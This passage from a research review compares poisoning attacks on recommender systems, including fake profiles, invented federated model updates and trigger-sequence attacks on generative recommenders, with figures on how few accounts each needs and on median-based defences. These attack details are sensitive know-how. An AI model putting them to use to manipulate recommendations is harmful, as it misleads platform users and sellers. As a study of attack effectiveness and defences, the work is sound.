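On the MovieLens datasets, invented model updates reached nearly all users, while fake clicks reached very few. On Steam, fake clicks alone reached three-quarters of users. The malicious accounts there outnumbered the average game's real interactions by more than eight to one. The situation was similar on the sparse Amazon data, where fake profiles had also worked well.

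FedRecAttack had no advantage with very few malicious accounts. On MovieLens-100K, it put the target item in the top ten for 0.1% of users when 1% of accounts were malicious, 0.8% at 2%, and 74% at 3%. A steady rise in most users' rankings would produce a jump like this, because the measure counts a user only once the item enters their top ten.

FedRecAttack also failed completely on all three datasets when no interactions were public. An attacker who can push an item hard still needs to know where the real users are. Fake profiles need filler items for a similar reason.

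Rong and colleagues also compare FedRecAttack with Huang's fake-profile attack, but the figures they list for Huang's attack match the gains Huang's group reported for unpopular films. Those figures may therefore come from Huang's own experiments, which used a different recommender.

### Reaching a chosen group with a few devices

In *Spattack*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used far fewer accounts: about two on MovieLens-100K, six on MovieLens-1M and eight on Steam. They wanted to show the target items to only one group of users. On all three datasets, the items reached the top five recommendations for everyone in that group.

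On MovieLens-100K, that group contained only the seven users who had interacted with all ten films used to define it. The targets also reached 6.3% of the other users, or about 59 people, so most of the audience was unintended. Even so, each malicious account brought in about 33 viewers. Each fake profile promoting Tang's tail venues brought in 1.8, although Tang's count covered a much longer recommendation list.

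Yan and colleagues don't say how popular their target items were. Their recommender used only eight numbers per vector, compared with 128 in Tang's experiments. It may have been unusually easy to attack, since PipAttack reached every user on MovieLens-1M with the same six or so accounts, though it reached nobody on Steam.

A server can limit the effect of a few extreme updates by taking the median of all updates instead of the average. This weakened Spattack on the MovieLens datasets, but it also made recommendations less accurate and stopped working once malicious accounts reached 1% of users.

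### Recommenders that generate the next item

A generative recommender gives each item an identifier made of several parts and predicts a user's next choice by producing those parts one at a time, as a language model produces words. AlignPoison attacks these systems with fake histories, so it is still a form of profile injection. But the recommender learns which items tend to follow a particular sequence, so the target competes mainly with those items.

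Zhang and colleagues, a different group from PipAttack's, chose targets from the least popular 20% of items and paired each with a trigger from the 20 most popular items. On MicroLens, a dataset of short-video views, the targets had one to five interactions each. The gains below are in top-ten hit ratio and, as in their Amazon test, cover only users who had just viewed the trigger.

The order of the fake views mattered much more than their number. When fake histories made up 1% of the total, random histories ending in the target raised the hit ratio by 1.3 percentage points. Inserting the trigger just before the target raised it by 9.8 points, with the same number of fake views of the target. AlignPoison, which also chooses the videos before the trigger, raised it by 23.0 points, and by 23.2 points with half as many fake histories.

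These gains apply only to users who have just chosen the trigger, so the share of all users reached would be much smaller. Each MicroLens trigger accounted for about 1% of views in the training data. If 1% of users have just watched the trigger, a gain of 23 points among them amounts to about 0.2% of all users, close to *IndirectAD*'s result for tail books. On one of the Amazon datasets, the most popular trigger accounted for about 6% of interactions and the average gain was 52 points, so the same calculation gives about 3%. These shares would grow as more people chose the trigger.

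Zhang and colleagues showed that fake profiles can promote an item with almost no history when the recommender gives enough weight to what came just before it. They did not vary the targets' popularity, so their results don't show whether popular items would have gained even more.

### Is newness itself the obstacle?

The federated experiments give the clearest evidence about the cause because they compared fake clicks with invented updates while keeping the recommender, the target and the number of accounts the same. On the MovieLens data, switching to invented updates increased the share of users who were shown Rong and colleagues' targets from at most 5% to nearly all. PipAttack did the same for the least popular film in the catalogue. Most of the difficulty in those systems therefore came from the small effect of each fake click.

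Lack of history is still a disadvantage in other systems. New items with ordinary photos ranked below chance in Liu and Larson's tests, and long-tail films were harder to promote through tags. To rank highly, an item needs an advantage such as clicks, matching text or a photo that resembles popular products. A new item has no clicks, and its photo or text may not help.

The attackers in these experiments also had very different powers. Normally only the seller can change a product's photo, and changing it helps only if the platform uses photos to rank items. Sending invented updates works only in a federated recommender that accepts them and shares its item vectors with participants. Someone who can only open accounts on an ordinary website can do neither, so the near-total exposure in federated systems is a poor guide to what that person could achieve.

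A direct test would count the accounts needed to get items with zero, five and 200 real interactions into users' lists, first with fake clicks and then with invented model updates. If the main obstacle is that each fake click has little effect, the gap in accounts needed between new and popular items should be much smaller with invented updates.
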